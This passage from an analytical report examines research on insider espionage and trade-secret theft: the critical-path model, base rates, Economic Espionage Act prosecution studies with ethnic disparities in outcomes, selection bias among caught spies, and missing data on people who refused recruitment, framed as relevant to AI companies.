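Shaw and Sellers built the model by combining earlier research, including a study of 24 convicted spies, 20 of whom had problems with alcohol. They apply it to three historical cases, none of which involved stealing a company's secrets: Benedict Arnold, who changed sides in the American War of Independence; Chelsea Manning, who leaked military files to WikiLeaks; and Aaron Alexis, who carried out a mass shooting at a Navy site.

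Another study Shaw and Sellers cite found that 92 per cent of insiders had suffered at least one bad event at work before giving secrets to a foreign government. The events included poor reviews, stressful conditions and quarrels, which most employees experience sooner or later. Without the figure for loyal colleagues, nobody can say how much such an event raises the risk of spying. Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

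Spying is so rare that even a good warning sign would mostly pick out innocent people. Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, notes that the FBI arrested 20 spies in 1984 and 1985, two exceptionally busy years, while more than 1.2 million Americans held top-secret clearances in 2015. Suppose ten of those 1.2 million were spies, and a warning sign appeared in 80 per cent of spies and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would pick out eight spies and about 60,000 loyal employees. The critical path is therefore more useful for deciding how to help an employee already in difficulty than for searching a whole workforce for spies.

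### Prosecutions for stealing company secrets

Someone who steals from the AI company they work for has more in common with Linwei Ding than with a soldier who sells codes. Two studies collected prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which applies to both economic espionage and ordinary trade-secret theft. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) covers 190 cases with 276 defendants up to 2020. Kim worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans that campaigns against discrimination. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) covers 253 cases with 419 defendants, 35 of them companies, up to June 2021.

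Both studies recorded whom the theft would allegedly have helped, but not why defendants stole, and Ding's case showed that the two can differ. Kim found that 46 per cent of defendants allegedly stole for someone in China and 42 per cent for an American person or business. Fang and Li counted cases rather than defendants, and found 36 per cent for China and 51 per cent for the United States. Only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants faced a charge of economic espionage, so much of the theft that reaches the courts is ordinary business crime.

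Both studies used names to infer ethnicity, and both found differences in how cases ended:

| Outcome | Chinese names | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Never convicted, or convicted only of false statements and similar offences (Kim) | 25% | 11% (Western names) |
| Case dismissed or defendant acquitted (Fang and Li) | 30% | 18% (all others) |
| Average prison sentence (Kim) | 27 months | 12 months (Western names) |
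| Average prison sentence (Fang and Li) | 37 months | 25 months (all others) |

Kim describes people in the first row as possibly innocent or falsely accused, but acknowledges that prosecutors also drop cases for other reasons. He could not compare the value of what people stole, so some of the longer sentences may reflect more serious thefts.

Fang and Li used case outcomes to test for prejudice. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, a larger share of the cases against that group should fail. Cases against defendants with Chinese names did fail more often, which Fang and Li see as evidence that prejudice may have influenced charging decisions.

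The result is worrying, but there are possible explanations other than prejudice. Evidence in China may be harder to obtain, for instance. The failure rates also leave out 33 fugitives, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If courts had convicted every fugitive, the rates would have been 24 per cent for Chinese-named defendants and 17 per cent for others, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 7. Fang and Li reply that a person may flee because they expect unfair treatment, not because they are guilty.

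The two studies also leave out most of the professors whom prosecutors pursued over ties to China. Rowe, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, examined more than a dozen prominent prosecutions of professors since 2019 and found that none included a charge of economic espionage, although people had labelled the professors spies. Only 3 per cent of the cases Kim studied alleged theft from universities or government research institutions.

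### The spies nobody caught

All these samples depend on whom the authorities catch. Suppose 100 people spy for money and 100 from conviction, and investigators catch 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. A researcher who studied the 60 prisoners would conclude that money-driven spies outnumbered ideological ones by two to one, when the true split was even. In general,

observed ratio = true ratio × (chance of catching a money-driven spy / chance of catching an ideological one)

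The same formula can be run backwards on Herbig's latest group, in which 25 people spied mainly for money and 24 mainly from divided loyalties:

| Chance of catching a money-driven spy, compared with an ideological one | True share of money-driven spies in the two groups combined |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 68% |
| The same | 51% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
| Four times as high | 21% |

Money probably makes spies easier to catch. Spies who sell secrets have to find a buyer, who may be an undercover agent. Brian Orr, a former computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, sold sensitive data for $5,000 to an FBI agent he thought represented China. Sellers may also spend more than they can explain. Ana Montes, Cuba's unpaid spy in the Defense Intelligence Agency, avoided both risks. But people who leak secrets to the public for a cause alert the authorities at once, so the ideological spies most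 likely to be missing from the data are those who, like Montes, quietly help one government.

The samples may also make volunteers look more common than they are, because the FBI watches embassies and runs operations to trap people who offer secrets, while a patient recruiter can keep an agent away from both. Recent spies may seem to have shorter careers partly because the longest careers have not ended yet. The share who spied for at least five years fell from 37 per cent in Herbig's earliest group to 18 per cent in her latest, but a person who began in 2012 and spies for 20 years could not appear in a list that stops in 2015.

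Prosecutions can mislead about ethnicity in the same way. Two groups of engineers might be equal in size and equally likely to steal. If investigators look three times as hard at one group, and so catch three times as many thieves in it, that group will supply three-quarters of the defendants. Using those figures to justify even closer attention to that group would make the distortion worse.

### Confessions and missing refusals

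Spies can justify themselves in flattering ways, and even a complete list of spies would not solve that problem. The men in Project Slammer did not think of themselves as traitors. Spies' explanations can also change over time. Aldrich Ames later said he had wanted money because it showed he was not a failure, rather than for what it could buy. Herbig cites a psychiatrist, David Charney, who interviewed three spies and concluded that fear of failure often underlies greed. Three interviews are very few, but if Charney is right, a rich engineer who feels like a failure beside richer colleagues could have the same motive.

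The most serious gap in these studies is that they leave out people who refused to spy. Suppose an intelligence service offers money to 1,000 engineers and appeals to the loyalty of 50 others, and ten people in each group agree to spy. A study of the 20 spies would find the two motives equally common, even though the appeal to loyalty worked on one person in five and the offer of money on one in a hundred. A researcher would need data on the 1,030 people who refused to learn which approach works better.

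Refusals usually come to light by accident. Robert Oppenheimer's refusal became famous because officials later questioned his loyalty, and Djalali described his from prison. AI companies could begin to fill this gap by recording the approaches their staff report and turn down, and what they were offered. The record would still be incomplete, because an engineer who declines a vague invitation may never realise someone was trying to recruit her.
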